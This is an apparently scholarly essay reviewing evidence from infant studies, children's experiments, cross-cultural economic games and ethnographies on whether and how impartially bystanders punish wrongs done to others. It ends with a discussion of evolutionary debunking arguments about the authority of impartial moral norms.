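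The babies seem to be reacting to what the distributor does. They don't look longer when the experimenter just reveals two animals that already have unequal amounts, and they show no preference for even-handedness when the recipients are lifeless objects. They also have expectations about bystanders. Ten-month-olds looked surprised when a third character rewarded an unfair distributor, but only if that character could have seen the unfair division. Nine-month-olds were surprised when a third party hit the fair distributor, rather than the unfair one, with a stick.

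Surian and colleagues describe the expectation of equal shares as impartiality and count it among the better-supported parts of their proposal. This is a limited kind of impartiality, because in most of these scenes the distributor has no reason, such as kinship, to favour either recipient. When researchers supply a reason, the expectation changes. Toddlers expect a distributor who doesn't have enough for everybody to favour members of her own group, and they look longer when someone gives more to a subordinate than to a dominant character. Expecting people to favour their own group shows some understanding of how people behave, but it isn't identity-blind judgement.

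There is a similar doubt about helping. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* points out that a baby who sees one puppet help another could conclude that the helper is nice, or only that the two are close. People who choose sides by backing their friends need the second conclusion, because they have to work out who is allied with whom. Some results favour the first conclusion. Surian and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten-month-olds who had seen someone help expected her to share fairly too, while those who had seen her hinder did not. But babies may not be able to form much of a view of someone who behaves inconsistently, as most real people do. The eleven-month-olds in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did not reliably evaluate such characters.

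In their review, Surian and colleagues acknowledge that a baby may expect people to share equally without thinking that they *ought* to. Babies do connect fair sharing with praise and reward, but the researchers accept that this is only weak evidence of a sense of obligation, because people also reward those they like and hit those they don't. They found no evidence that babies link fairness to conflicting claims, which is where adults mostly argue about it. They also mention recent work suggesting that even preschoolers do not treat unfair sharing as a moral violation, and they call for replications across many laboratories.

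The largest gap in the evidence is geographical. Surian and colleagues know of only one published study of how toddlers in small-scale societies react to unequal shares. It compared children aged 12 to 20 months in Sweden with children from two Kenyan peoples. The Swedish children looked longer at unequal divisions, Kikuyu children looked equally long at both kinds, and Samburu children looked longer at equal ones. Perhaps a year of family life is enough to teach a child what sharing normally looks like, or perhaps looking times do not mean the same thing everywhere. Neither possibility supports the claim that an expectation of equal shares is part of human nature, and one study is far too little to settle the question.

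### "That's not how you do it"

A child's spoken objection needs less interpretation. One of the review's three authors was walking his daughter to kindergarten when she said it was unfair that her teacher had favourites. He asked why the teacher, as the boss, shouldn't have favourites if she liked. The girl answered that the other children would feel bad. She was already holding someone with power over her to a standard on behalf of others.

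The standard experiments use a puppet. In a 2008 study by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, an adult taught children an invented game, and a puppet then joined in and played it wrong. Three-year-olds objected, and often told the puppet what one must or must not do. Two-year-olds also reacted to the mistake, but seldom in such general terms. The three-year-olds objected much less when the puppet's movements broke no rule. The puppet had done the children no harm, and they could have let it play its own way.

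This protest is the first good evidence of an agent-neutral standard. The children had watched someone play the game once or twice, and they assumed that anybody who played should do the same. But nobody is harmed when a puppet plays a made-up game badly, so the protest shows that children enforce conventions, not that they defend victims. In other experiments, three-year-olds also protest when a puppet damages something that belongs to someone else, and they may tell on the culprit afterwards.

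Marco Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello found in 2012 that three-year-olds corrected a member of their own group more than an outsider for breaking the rules of a game, but protested about equally at both for a moral wrong. This distinction makes sense, because a foreigner may play by other rules at home, but tearing someone's picture does the same damage whoever does it. The finding also fits Tomasello's claim that children of this age begin to speak for their group, though they have by then spent three years hearing adults say "we don't do that", which may also explain it.

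### From telling off to paying

Protesting requires little sacrifice, as does most of what looks like punishment in toddlers. Kenward and Östh (2012), in *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, describe an experiment by Hamlin and others in which children of about 20 months had to take a treat from one puppet to give to another. They tended to take it from the puppet that had behaved badly. But they had to take it from one of the puppets, so the result may show which one they preferred to spare.

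Kenward and Östh wanted four-year-olds to hand out punishments themselves. An ethics board in Uppsala rejected two designs in which the children would have believed the punishment was real, so the researchers used dolls. Two experimenters acted out a story for each of 32 children. One child doll insulted and attacked another without provocation, and an adult doll then told either the aggressor or, in half of the stories, the victim that there would be no sweets and no television. The experimenters then told the story again and let the child decide what the adult doll would do.

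Young children readily copy adults, even when the adult's actions make no sense. After four-year-olds saw an adult punish the attacker in a story, they punished or told off the attacker in 34% of their retellings and never the victim. After seeing the adult punish the victim, they still punished or told off the attacker in 22% of retellings and followed the adult's example in only 14%. Many of them evidently thought the adult had punished the wrong character and corrected the story, which is good evidence that four-year-olds have a view about who deserves punishment.

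They were not eager for the job, however. In nearly half of the retellings the children had the grown-up do nothing at all, and half of them never punished or told off anyone. When they could choose between the adult doll that had punished and one that had stood by, they picked the punisher 37% of the time if it had punished the attacker and 40% if it had punished the victim. (Some seem to have chosen a doll because it was red.)

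The dolls also presented punishment as something an adult does to children, which may be how children first understand it. According to Surian and colleagues, 17-month-olds expect a leader to step in when a member of the group takes more than its share, but don't expect this of an ordinary member, who might be afraid of the culprit. Leaders, like the chimpanzees that police fights, risk little by intervening, and parents risk even less. It is harder to explain why a bystander with no authority would intervene, and the evidence of children doing so comes from older children.

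By about six, children will give up sweets of their own to punish selfishness towards someone else. In experiments reported in 2015, Katherine McAuliffe, Jillian Jordan and Felix Warneken told children how one absent child proposed to divide sweets with another. The participant could accept the division or cancel it so that neither child got anything, and in some rounds she had to give up some of her own sweets to cancel. Six-year-olds cancelled selfish divisions more often than equal ones even when they had to give up sweets, though less often than when they did not. Five-year-olds did not distinguish between selfish and equal divisions. Six-year-olds also cancelled unequal divisions more often when the proposer had been selfish than when he had been generous.

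The man in the queue does something similar, but he has to face the stallholder, whereas the children never met the pair whose sweets they were deciding about, so nobody could retaliate against them. But an adult was running the game, and a six-year-old may well have wanted that adult's approval.

Children often help a victim rather than punish the offender. Kanakogi and colleagues cite work in which young children could either take a stolen object away from the thief or return it to its owner, and they mostly returned it. The chimpanzees that Riedl tested with a trapdoor could not return what was stolen, so a fair comparison between the species would need to offer both options.

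### Whose side a six-year-old is on

Costly punishment favours the child's own group almost as soon as it appears. Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken (2014) divided six- and eight-year-olds into invented groups and let them cancel selfish divisions of sweets. Six-year-olds punished more often when the selfish child came from the other group, and also when the child who lost out came from their own. Eight-year-olds punished more overall, and punished selfish members of their own group as often as outsiders, but they still punished more often when the victim came from their own group. The groups were arbitrary and only minutes old, so one would expect loyalty to a real village or family to bias punishment more.

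This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that three-year-olds protested equally at wrongs by insiders and outsiders. The results may differ because breaking a toy is more shocking than sharing stingily. It may also be that people are even-handed when they only have to speak, but choosier about whom they defend when they have to give up sweets to do it.

Children also do not hold themselves to the rule they enforce on others. Surian and colleagues note that in many cultures, young children who are asked to share goods keep most of them, and keep more than adults do. For a year or two, then, a child may condemn a stranger's greed while still being greedy. This fits DeScioli and Kurzban's view that condemnation and conscience are separate mechanisms, but it could also reflect weak self-control, since children also have trouble resisting sweets they agree they ought not to eat.

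Bailey House and colleagues studied 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies and reported in 2020 that third-party punishment emerged in middle childhood in all six and developed in similar ways. In only some of the societies, what children heard about how people ought to behave began to influence their punishing at about the same age. Readiness to punish therefore seems to develop on much the same schedule in different places, with local rules increasingly influencing what children use it for from middle childhood.

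### What the order of development supports

The theories of origin depend on different parts of this sequence. If fairness evolved through the choice of partners, as Baumard, André and Sperber hold, children should notice early who shares fairly and prefer those people, but they need not punish anyone. This theory depends most on the infant studies, so it would be weakened most if the preference for helpers and fair sharers turned out to be an artefact. Signalling theories assume much the same ability in the audience, because a punisher gains nothing from people who can't judge character. Evidence that young children punish more when a possible partner is watching would support these theories more than evidence that a baby punishes alone in front of a screen.

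Cultural group selection requires children to learn the norms around them and enforce those norms on other people at some personal sacrifice, but it does not require sophisticated abilities in infants. Three-year-olds' readiness to enforce the rules of an invented game after a single lesson is almost exactly what the theory predicts, as is the growing influence of local rules in middle childhood. The timing also fits Tomasello's theory, but he derives fairness from working with partners, and if four-month-olds do expect equal shares, they developed that expectation without ever having worked with anyone.

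DeScioli and Kurzban's theory requires children to judge the act even when a friend did it. Eight-year-olds partly meet this requirement, because they punish selfish members of their own group as readily as selfish outsiders. Six-year-olds punish their own group less readily, which suggests that siding with one's group comes more easily and that judging acts has to replace it. These ages don't show whether maturation or schooling causes the change.

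Children probably begin to evaluate how others behave early, though the evidence for this in the first year of life is weaker than it seemed a decade ago. At about three they begin to enforce standards that apply to anyone, and at about six they will give up something of their own to do so. Favouritism is present throughout. Toddlers expect a person distributing resources to look after her own group, and eight-year-olds give up more to punish on a teammate's behalf, although they punish members of their own group as readily as outsiders.

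## Do adults punish wrongs done to others, and how impartially?

Many adults will pay to punish someone for being selfish towards a stranger, much as the six-year-olds gave up their own sweets. Most of the evidence comes from a game that the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher introduced in 2004. Researchers have since run the game in villages and camps in several parts of the world, but they disagree about how far the results apply to bystanders who meet a real wrongdoer and have no money from an experimenter to spend on punishment.

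### Fining a stranger in Zurich

Fehr and Fischbacher thought that communities could enforce few norms if only victims punished, because many violations, such as failing to vote, do not hurt anyone in particular. To find out whether uninvolved people would punish, they put 66 students in Zurich into anonymous groups of three. One student, the allocator, received 100 points worth 30 Swiss francs and could give up to half of them to a second student, the recipient, who had none. The third party received 50 points and could spend any of them on fining the allocator, who lost three points for each point spent. The recipient got nothing from the fines. The students played only once, so third parties could not profit from changing the allocator's later behaviour.

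About 60% of the 22 third parties fined allocators who gave less than half. The less an allocator gave, the more points third parties spent on fines, up to an average of 14 for an allocator who gave nothing. That allocator lost 42 points and kept 58, so the fines removed most of the gain from giving nothing but still left 8 points more than an equal split would have.

In another experiment with 92 students, recipients punished more harshly as victims than as third parties. They could spend points to fine their own allocator in one condition and an allocator from a different group in the other. For every 10 points an allocator fell short of an equal split, victims spent about 4.5 points and third parties about 2.1. About 39% never punished as third parties, and 26% never punished as victims. Only the victims' fines were heavy enough to make an equal split the allocator's most profitable choice.

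The motive for these fines is harder to establish. A third party with 50 points is poorer than an allocator who keeps 90, so some may have imposed fines out of envy rather than because they thought the recipient deserved better. A further experiment gives some evidence against this. Two players each chose whether to cooperate or defect, and a third party could then fine either of them. Eleven of the 24 third parties fined a defector whose partner had cooperated. Five also fined players who had both defected. Envy can't explain those five, because the third party had 40 points and each of the players had only 25. But five students is a small number, and two third parties even fined people who had cooperated with a defector.

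Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002), in *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, argued that competition between cultural groups could explain such behaviour, whereas kinship, repeated dealings, reputation and signalling could not. But what people gain in a particular game does not by itself show why they evolved to behave as they do. The review *Punishment: one tool, many uses* points out that third-party punishment is puzzling mainly if we assume that the punisher and the target will never meet again. *The Psychologist* reports a similar objection from the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, that our ancestors would hardly ever have punished anonymously, so selection could not have adapted them to do it.

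### From the Hadza to Accra

If students in rich countries punish strangers because humans evolved to do so, people elsewhere should do it too. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) tested 1,762 adults from 15 populations with several games. In their version of the third-party game, the allocator divided a day's wage with another player. The third party received half a day's wage and could pay a fifth of it to make the allocator lose three times that payment. If the day's wage was $100 and the allocator kept $90, a punisher paid $10 and left the allocator with $60.

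In every population, more people punished as the allocator's gift shrank from half towards nothing. Overall, two thirds would punish an allocator who gave nothing, ranging from about 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania to over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Differences between populations accounted for about 38% of the variation in people's readiness to punish, while age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth together explained only 11%.

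Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2007), in *More ‘altruistic’ punishment in larger societies*, suspected that some societies punished more than others because they were larger. The table gives their figures for the 12 societies that played the third-party game. The last column shows the average smallest share of the money that an allocator could give without a third party wanting to punish.

| Society | Livelihood | People in the local group | Smallest unpunished share |
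|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza (Tanzania) | Foraging | 33 | 6% |
| Shuar (Ecuador) | Horticulture | 100 | 19% |
| Yasawa (Fiji) | Horticulture | 104 | 5% |
| Sursurunga (Papua New Guinea) | Horticulture | 215 | 10% |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | Horticulture, foraging | 230 | 4% |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | Horticulture, foraging | 242 | 31% |
| Isanga (Tanzania) | Agriculture | 1,500 | 31% |
| Sanquianga (Colombia) | Fishing | 1,900 | 24% |
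| Samburu (Kenya) | Herding | 2,000 | 19% |
| Maragoli (Kenya) | Agriculture | 3,067 | 33% |
| Gusii (Kenya) | Agriculture | 3,580 | 41% |
| Accra (Ghana) | Wage work | 2,000,000 | 26% |

Marlowe and colleagues ranked the societies by size and found a correlation of about 0.7 between size and punishment. The Au and the Shuar punish more than expected for their size. Marlowe and colleagues attribute this to the frequent warfare both peoples experienced until about 30 years earlier, since a group at war needs to make its members do their share. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the two exceptions.

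*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) examined the same pattern while controlling for other differences between people. The statistical model predicted that the most common response would be never to punish in a community of 50, and to punish anything less than an equal split in a community of 5,000. Contact with markets, measured by how much of their food people bought, predicted more generous gifts but had no clear relation to third-party punishment. Followers of Christianity or Islam punished more than others, but few participants belonged to neither religion.

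Henrich's explanation is that a bad reputation spreads easily through a small village, so people can simply refuse to deal with a cheat. In a town, many of the people the cheat meets next won't know about him, so someone has to punish him directly. Espín and colleagues add that punishing is more dangerous in a close-knit community, because it can ruin a relationship that would have lasted for decades or provoke revenge on the punisher's family, and the culprit may be a relative.

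This is a good explanation, but leaving out Accra, whose participants worked for small firms around the city, the analysis of third-party punishment covered 227 people from only 15 communities. Larger communities also tend to have more schools, courts and police. Marlowe and colleagues describe police, judges and jailers as full-time third-party punishers, and people used to them may find it natural for an outsider to fine a cheat. Allocators also usually gave less when a third party could punish them than when there was no third party.

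*The 'spiteful' origins of human cooperation* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2010) reports that people in small societies were less generous than those in larger ones but no less ready to punish on their own behalf. Their reluctance to punish on behalf of others fits poorly with the view that people punish strangers because a psychology adapted to small groups misfires in a world of strangers. If that view were right, people who still live in small groups should punish at least as readily as anyone else. A defender could reply that the Hadza have easier ways of dealing with a selfish neighbour and see no reason to pay to punish one. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the punishment seen in Zurich came from norms that the students had learned.

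### What the game may have suggested to them

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that punishment experiments show what people will do under the experimenters' rules, but not how real communities sustain cooperation. In ethnographies of small societies without courts, he found plenty of gossip, ridicule and avoidance, but little evidence that individuals made large sacrifices to punish anyone. When people did impose harsh sanctions, they usually agreed on them first, which made punishing safer for each of them. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles built their model of coordinated punishment on much the same observation. They and Guala still disagree, mainly about how much punishers risk once they have agreed to act together.

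Other critics doubt the laboratory results themselves. A third party who is given money and can only keep it or spend it on punishment may guess what the experimenters want to see. Fehr and Fischbacher also asked third parties to decide in advance how they would respond to each possible division, which gave them answers about divisions that allocators rarely chose. They worried that this method might dampen people's emotions and so reduce punishment. Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough suspected that the method increases punishment, because people overestimate how angry another person's loss will make them.

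In 2013, Pedersen and two colleagues reported an experiment designed to avoid such problems. Victims of an unfair division punished the person responsible, but witnesses did not, and witnesses mostly felt envy of the unfair person's gains. A second experiment suggested that people asked to imagine the situation misjudge how they would feel in it. In 2018, Pedersen and other colleagues reported five experiments that used insults instead of money. Participants punished someone who had insulted them and, to a lesser degree, someone who had insulted their friend. They became somewhat angry when they saw a stranger insulted, but in four of the five experiments they did not punish on the stranger's behalf. In the fifth they did, but they may have been trying to avoid criticism from other bystanders.

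Jillian Jordan, Katherine McAuliffe and David Rand ran an experiment that did not support the critics. They varied how much money third parties had and whether they decided in advance how much to punish. Neither change significantly affected the amount of punishment, which was associated with anger rather than envy. However, punishing was still the obvious thing to do in the game, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the objection about advance decisions than against the one about participants guessing the experimenters' wishes.

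An experimenter can remove that suggestion by staging a violation in public. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, observed how passers-by treated people who broke a norm. Some confronted the violator, and others punished indirectly, by later withholding help. Unlike participants in the laboratory, they did neither more often when the violation was worse. People worried more about retaliation when the violation was more serious, presumably because someone who flagrantly breaks a rule seems more likely to retaliate. An allocator in Zurich could not retaliate, which may be why the fines there rose steadily with the severity of the offence.

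### Deserters, gossips and village courts

The clearest case of costly punishment in a society without central government comes from the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa who raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd collected accounts of 88 recent raids and published the results in 2011. Several hundred warriors typically took part, and most of them were not related and did not deal with each other every day. Some deserted or hung back when the fighting began. If the community decided that a man had behaved badly, his age-mates might tie him to a tree and whip him, or make him give up an animal.

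The Turkana punish free-riders in a group far too large for kinship or personal ties to hold together, as theories of cultural group selection predict. But the punishers have a stake in the deserter's courage, because they may have to fight beside him on the next raid. Each also takes little personal risk, since the community acts together. The norm also applies only among insiders, since the raids are meant to take other people's cattle.

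Among the Ju/'hoansi, foragers of the Kalahari, punishment consists mostly of talk. In 2005, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner analysed 308 conversations in which people discussed each other's behaviour. They criticised much more than they praised, usually in a group and often through jokes and mockery, which let them make a point without starting a fight. Third-party judgement is therefore common among the Ju/'hoansi, but people who take part, for example by joining in laughter at a stingy neighbour, give up very little.

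Village courts give bystanders a more formal role. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield, Ringen and colleagues, 2023) describes Wiessner's later study of 333 customary court cases among the Enga, farmers in Papua New Guinea. Third parties often played an important part, but mainly to restore relations between the people in dispute. Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield studied 444 confirmed transgressions among the Mentawai, horticulturalists in Indonesia, and found no evidence that third parties punished anyone. The victims or other aggrieved people usually demanded the penalty. Third parties frequently mediated, and often helped the two sides cooperate again.

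The third party in the Zurich game could only take money away from the allocator, whereas a mediator in the market might persuade the stallholder to hand over the missing ten and the tourist to stop shouting. Many of the children and adults in earlier experiments also preferred helping the victim to punishing the offender. The Mentawai and Enga cases suggest that this preference exists outside the laboratory too. But mediators are useful mainly to people who will go on living together, so one would be less useful in the market, because the tourist is flying home.

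Garfield and colleagues also used ethnographies of 131 mostly non-industrial societies to code how each punished adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and offences concerning food or religion. Penalties that damage a person's reputation were more common in egalitarian societies and in those that did not store food, while fines and other material penalties were more common where people stored food. Execution was somewhat more common in societies with social classes. This does not support Wrangham's hypothesis that egalitarian bands killed their bullies, though it does not refute it either, since the coding covered only certain offences. Closely related cultures did not reliably punish in similar ways, which suggests that forms of punishment change quickly.

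We can learn little from these ethnographies about who did the punishing, because Garfield and colleagues counted penalties from victims, neighbours and officials alike. Victims may act against a wrong when the wider community does not. On Tikopia in the Solomon Islands, for example, people considered it right for a wronged husband or wife to act, perhaps with the help of relatives, but there was no general public response.

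In a diary study in an industrial society, Catherine Molho and her colleagues followed 257 people for two weeks and in 2020 reported how they had responded to 1,507 norm violations. People were more likely to confront an offender if they were the victim, had more power, or valued their relationship with the offender. They were more likely to gossip if they had less power or the offence was severe. These results fit the pattern among chimpanzees, where a strong animal can intervene at less risk, and the passers-by's worries about retaliation. On this evidence, the man in the queue is more likely to gossip about the stallholder than to confront him.

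Someone who sees a wrong can also tell strangers about it online. *Morality in the anthropocene* (Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel, 2024) reviews evidence that North American adults learn about more immoral acts online than from print, radio and television combined, and that these acts provoke more outrage than acts encountered in person. It argues that the quantity of extreme moral content online increases public shaming, and that the distance between punisher and offender encourages people to display their virtue. Online shaming shows that people readily punish on behalf of strangers when it is easy and others are watching, but it is poor evidence that they would do so in person, in a market for example, when it is risky and nobody is watching.

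### Whose friend is the culprit?

Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr tested impartiality directly in 2006, with members of two small groups in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. They used the third-party game but varied which group each player came from. In some trios all three came from the same group, while in others the allocator, the recipient or the third party was the outsider.

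Third parties punished much more when the victim came from their own group, whichever group the allocator belonged to. The eight-year-olds who cancelled selfish divisions of sweets showed a similar pattern. Allocators expected a third party from their own group to be lenient, and gave less when one was in charge of punishing.

Friendship has a more complicated effect. Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, asked Chinese undergraduates to imagine that somebody had divided 100 yuan with a partner, and gave them 50 yuan they could spend on punishment. In the first experiment, with 136 students, participants punished a friend less than a stranger for cheating somebody they didn't know. In the next experiment, the culprit was always the participant's friend, and participants punished him more for cheating another of his own friends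 than for cheating a stranger.

The last experiment, with 112 students, compared all four combinations of the culprit being a friend or a stranger to the participant and to the victim. An impartial judge would have spent the same amount in all four. When the culprit kept 90 yuan, participants spent an average of 35 yuan if he was a stranger to both, 30 if he was a friend of both, and between 23 and 25 if he was a friend of only one.

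Participants punished a stranger less for cheating his own friend than for cheating another stranger, so they were not simply treating cheating a friend as a worse wrong. Xiang and colleagues use deterrence theory to explain the pattern. If my friend cheats his other friends, he may cheat me, whereas if he cheats only strangers, I am probably safe. Participants reported feeling more threatened when the culprit had the same relation to them as to the victim, and this statistically accounted for at least part of the difference in punishment.

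The experiment used imagined friends, and participants rated the threat just before deciding how much to punish, which may have prompted them to consider it. Still, the result suggests that punishment can look impartial when it is mainly self-interested. Someone who punishes a friend for cheating another friend may mainly be worried about being cheated himself. By the same reasoning, he would have little to fear from a friend who cheats only strangers.

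Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2018) used reports of immoral acts in daily life to study when people want the culprit punished. The desire grew steadily with closeness to the victim and shrank with closeness to the culprit. The study measured what people wanted, not what they did, but if the desire itself is partial, the partiality does not come only from fear of confronting a friend.

People do abandon their relatives over some offences. In the East African kingdom of Ganda, according to an ethnography that Garfield and colleagues quote, a clan would disown a member guilty of incest rather than shield him, and the district chief would try him and put him to death. The Ifugao similarly stopped defending relatives accused of sorcery. These cases show that a society can override family loyalty, but neither society did so for wrongs in general, and Ganda clans had good reason not to defy a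 chief who could execute people.

### How the four accounts compare

The accounts of origin predict different things about how much bystanders will risk, how much an audience will affect them, whom they will favour, and how their behaviour will change with community size. Tomasello and the side-taking theorists did not set out to explain payments in economic games, so some of these predictions have to be inferred from the rest of their theories.

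| Account | Cost to the punisher | Audience | Favouritism | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between groups, and coalitions | People accept a cost, but less when they act together | Not essential | The same rules for insiders, little protection for outsiders | More direct punishment in larger communities |
| Reputation and partner choice | Others repay it with trust, or people just avoid the culprit | People punish more when watched | Even-handed where people can compare verdicts | Works best where people know one another |
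| Choosing the same side | Small for those on the larger side | Verdicts need to be public | Rules override friendship when others also judge the act | A stronger pull in large crowds |
| Seeing oneself as one of "us" | People accept some cost out of duty | People also judge when unobserved | The same standard for every member of the group | Members of every culture enforce its norms |

Cultural group selection best explains why people in larger societies, such as the Gusii, punish more than people in smaller ones, such as the Hadza. It also fits the evidence from the Turkana raids and the lack of protection for outsiders. It has more trouble explaining leniency towards friends, since a friend who cheats harms the group as much as anyone else does, and the Mentawai, who seem to maintain their norms without third-party punishment. Boehm's theory of coalitions also fits the Turkana's collective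 sanctions, but he developed it for small egalitarian bands, which punish the least in these games.

People in Zurich paid to punish wrongdoers anonymously, which counts against reputation theories unless they were following habits formed in a world where others usually find out. Those theories fit daily life better, since people gossip about offenders and avoid them much more than they confront them. The cross-cultural data are closer to the version in which people rely on knowing whom to avoid, and so hardly need to punish at all. If people punished mainly to signal their own trustworthiness, we might expect a good deal of punishment in small communities, where everyone would hear of it.

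DeScioli and Kurzban's theory can explain why bystanders sometimes condemn a friend and sometimes excuse him, but neither the games nor the diaries varied whether other bystanders had already taken a side. The fifth insult experiment fits the theory, since participants may have punished to avoid criticism from the other people present. The mediators among the Enga and the Mentawai fit it less well. DeScioli and Kurzban assume that a bystander with ties to both parties has to offend one of them, but a mediator may keep both as friends. People who trust their mediators have less need of a rule that puts all bystanders on the same side.

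Tomasello's theory is more about objecting to wrongs than paying to punish them, and the Ju/'hoansi object constantly. Highlanders in Papua New Guinea protected victims from their own group, even against other members, which is also close to his idea of a standard that holds for anyone who is one of "us". But he would expect people everywhere to enforce their group's norms out of duty, whereas about 72% of the Hadza and Tsimane third parties kept their money instead of paying to punish an allocator who gave nothing. They may not have thought their norms applied to dividing an experimenter's cash. If so, the game measures how far people apply their norms to strangers and money, as well as how ready they are to punish.

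## Does its origin support or undermine the authority of impartial norms?

If one of these accounts is right, the man in the queue objects because people who objected to other people's wrongs once had more partners, safer quarrels or stronger groups. The tourist could still ask whether the stallholder really wronged her, or whether the man only felt what his ancestors' success had disposed him to feel. A debunking argument concludes that a belief loses its justification because its cause had nothing to do with its truth. *Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane 2014) gives the example of cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great, then discover that they admire him only because they were brainwashed. He might still be great, but they no longer have any reason to think so.

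### From natural selection to moral doubt

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Sharon Street. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, aims it at realism, the view that some claims about value are true independently of everyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after careful reflection. Applied to morality, it runs roughly as follows:

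1. Natural selection strongly influenced what people tend to value and condemn.
2. If realism is true, the truth about right and wrong does not depend on what people value or condemn.
3. Selection therefore either had nothing to do with that truth or favoured ancestors who could grasp it.
4. If it had nothing to do with the truth, most of our moral judgements are probably mistaken, barring an extraordinary coincidence.
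5. The claim that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths is a poor scientific explanation.
6. If realism is true, we therefore have no good reason to trust our moral judgements.

Street finds this conclusion far-fetched and gives up realism instead. If moral truths depend in some way on what people value, it is no coincidence that those truths and people's values overlap. Richard Joyce, who made a similar argument in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), was more willing to accept the scepticism. On his view, people think in moral terms because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and this leaves their moral beliefs without justification.

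Street thinks people inherit tendencies that are simpler than opinions, like a bird's urge to feed its young or a chimpanzee's sense that a favour calls for one in return. The first premise therefore does not require opinions themselves to be inherited. Language and reflection came much later, and people can reject the judgements their tendencies incline them towards. But if humans had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own and whose females soon accept the killer as a mate, our considered opinions about infanticide would probably be different too.

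Street argues that if selection shaped our moral judgements independently of moral truth, they could be true only by luck, just as a boat steered by wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. A realist may answer that reflection can correct our errors. Street replies that people can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, so if selection distorted those as well, reflection is also unreliable.

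Street thinks a simpler explanation does better than the alternative view that selection favoured people who saw the truth. On her account, people feel that a favour deserves a return because those who returned favours did well, just as a hand jerks back from a hot surface because animals with that reflex survived better. This explanation holds whether or not favours really deserve a return. It also explains judgements that many people now reject, such as that outsiders matter less. A realist who rejects that judgement too can hardly say that our ancestors believed it because it was true.

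Some philosophers think this dismisses the realist too quickly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that evolved moral attitudes could track moral facts. This is easiest to explain if moral facts are ordinary natural facts. If wrongness were whatever destroys cooperation, selection could have favoured people who noticed it, just as it favoured people who noticed fires and predators. Street thinks this only postpones the problem, because somebody has to judge that wrongness is the destruction of cooperation and not, say, disloyalty to kin, and selection will have influenced that judgement too.

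### What selection explains about a bystander

One of Street's examples is the judgement that if someone deliberately harms you, you have a reason to shun him or seek his punishment. Biologists can explain this judgement, which the tourist makes, by the advantages of returning favours and injuries. The man behind her lost nothing, so a debunker needs one of the accounts of third-party judgement to explain his reaction. Some of these accounts cast more doubt than others on whether his judgement is true.

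DeScioli and Kurzban's theory is probably the most threatening to moral realism. Almost any shared rule would put bystanders on the same side, so a rule that entitled hungry people to other people's food could have felt as binding as a rule against theft. Reputation theories are nearly as threatening. On these theories, people who condemned cheats gained partners because others trusted them, whether or not cheating was really wrong. Even the feeling that a norm comes from outside us, which Stanford explains by its use in choosing partners, could have evolved without any moral truth behind it.

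Tomasello's hunters are a harder case for the debunker. Each realised that his partner could do his job, and this belief was useful because it was true. Selection may therefore have favoured people who grasped a fact that matters to impartial judgement, that one's own position is nothing special. But this is not itself a moral fact, and Pettit would say Tomasello never gets from it to a moral one.

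The conclusion also depends on how much of the behaviour natural selection explains. If the students in Zurich fined strangers because they had grown up with courts and police, natural selection explains less of their behaviour than the debunker needs. This may not help a realist much, because culture would then explain more of it, and norms that helped a town grow need not be true either.

### The one principle that evolution does not favour

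The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer agrees that selection explains many moral intuitions but thinks it doesn't explain all of them. In *The Expanding Circle* (2011; first published 1981), he traces altruism to a genetic drive to protect relatives and members of one's community, and argues that people have since developed it into an ethic they choose. An extract in *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004) describes the circle of moral concern widening from family and tribe to nation and race, then to all human beings. Singer thinks it should keep widening until it includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain, since stopping at our own species would be as arbitrary as stopping at our own race.

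De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) replied to Street in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They build on a problem that troubled the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who found two conflicting principles equally rational. One is egoism, the principle that each person should do what is best for himself. The other is universal benevolence, the principle that he should give anyone else's good as much weight as his own, unless it is smaller, less certain or harder for him to bring about. Sidgwick considered his greatest book a failure because he could not choose between them.

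De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution settles the matter in favour of impartiality. Selection readily explains why people put themselves and their families first, so the apparent obviousness of these priorities is little evidence for them. It does not explain universal benevolence, since anyone who acted on that principle would have spent time and food on other people's children. They think people recognise the principle by reasoning. In their account, the ability to reason evolved because it was useful for discovering truths, and some of those truths turned out to be moral ones. On this view, the man's urge to spare his brother comes from selection, while reasoning leads him to think that the tourist's loss matters as much as a similar loss to his brother would.

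This argument works better against favouring relatives than against egoism. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, points out that an evolutionary explanation has to compare dispositions, and people who always did what was best for themselves might well leave fewer descendants than people who made sacrifices for their children. Evolution does not fully explain ordinary family duties either. Hooker imagines a man, too old to father more children, who can help his very elderly mother, his adult daughter or himself. Under common-sense morality, he should help his mother if she would benefit much more than the others, though this would not give him more descendants.

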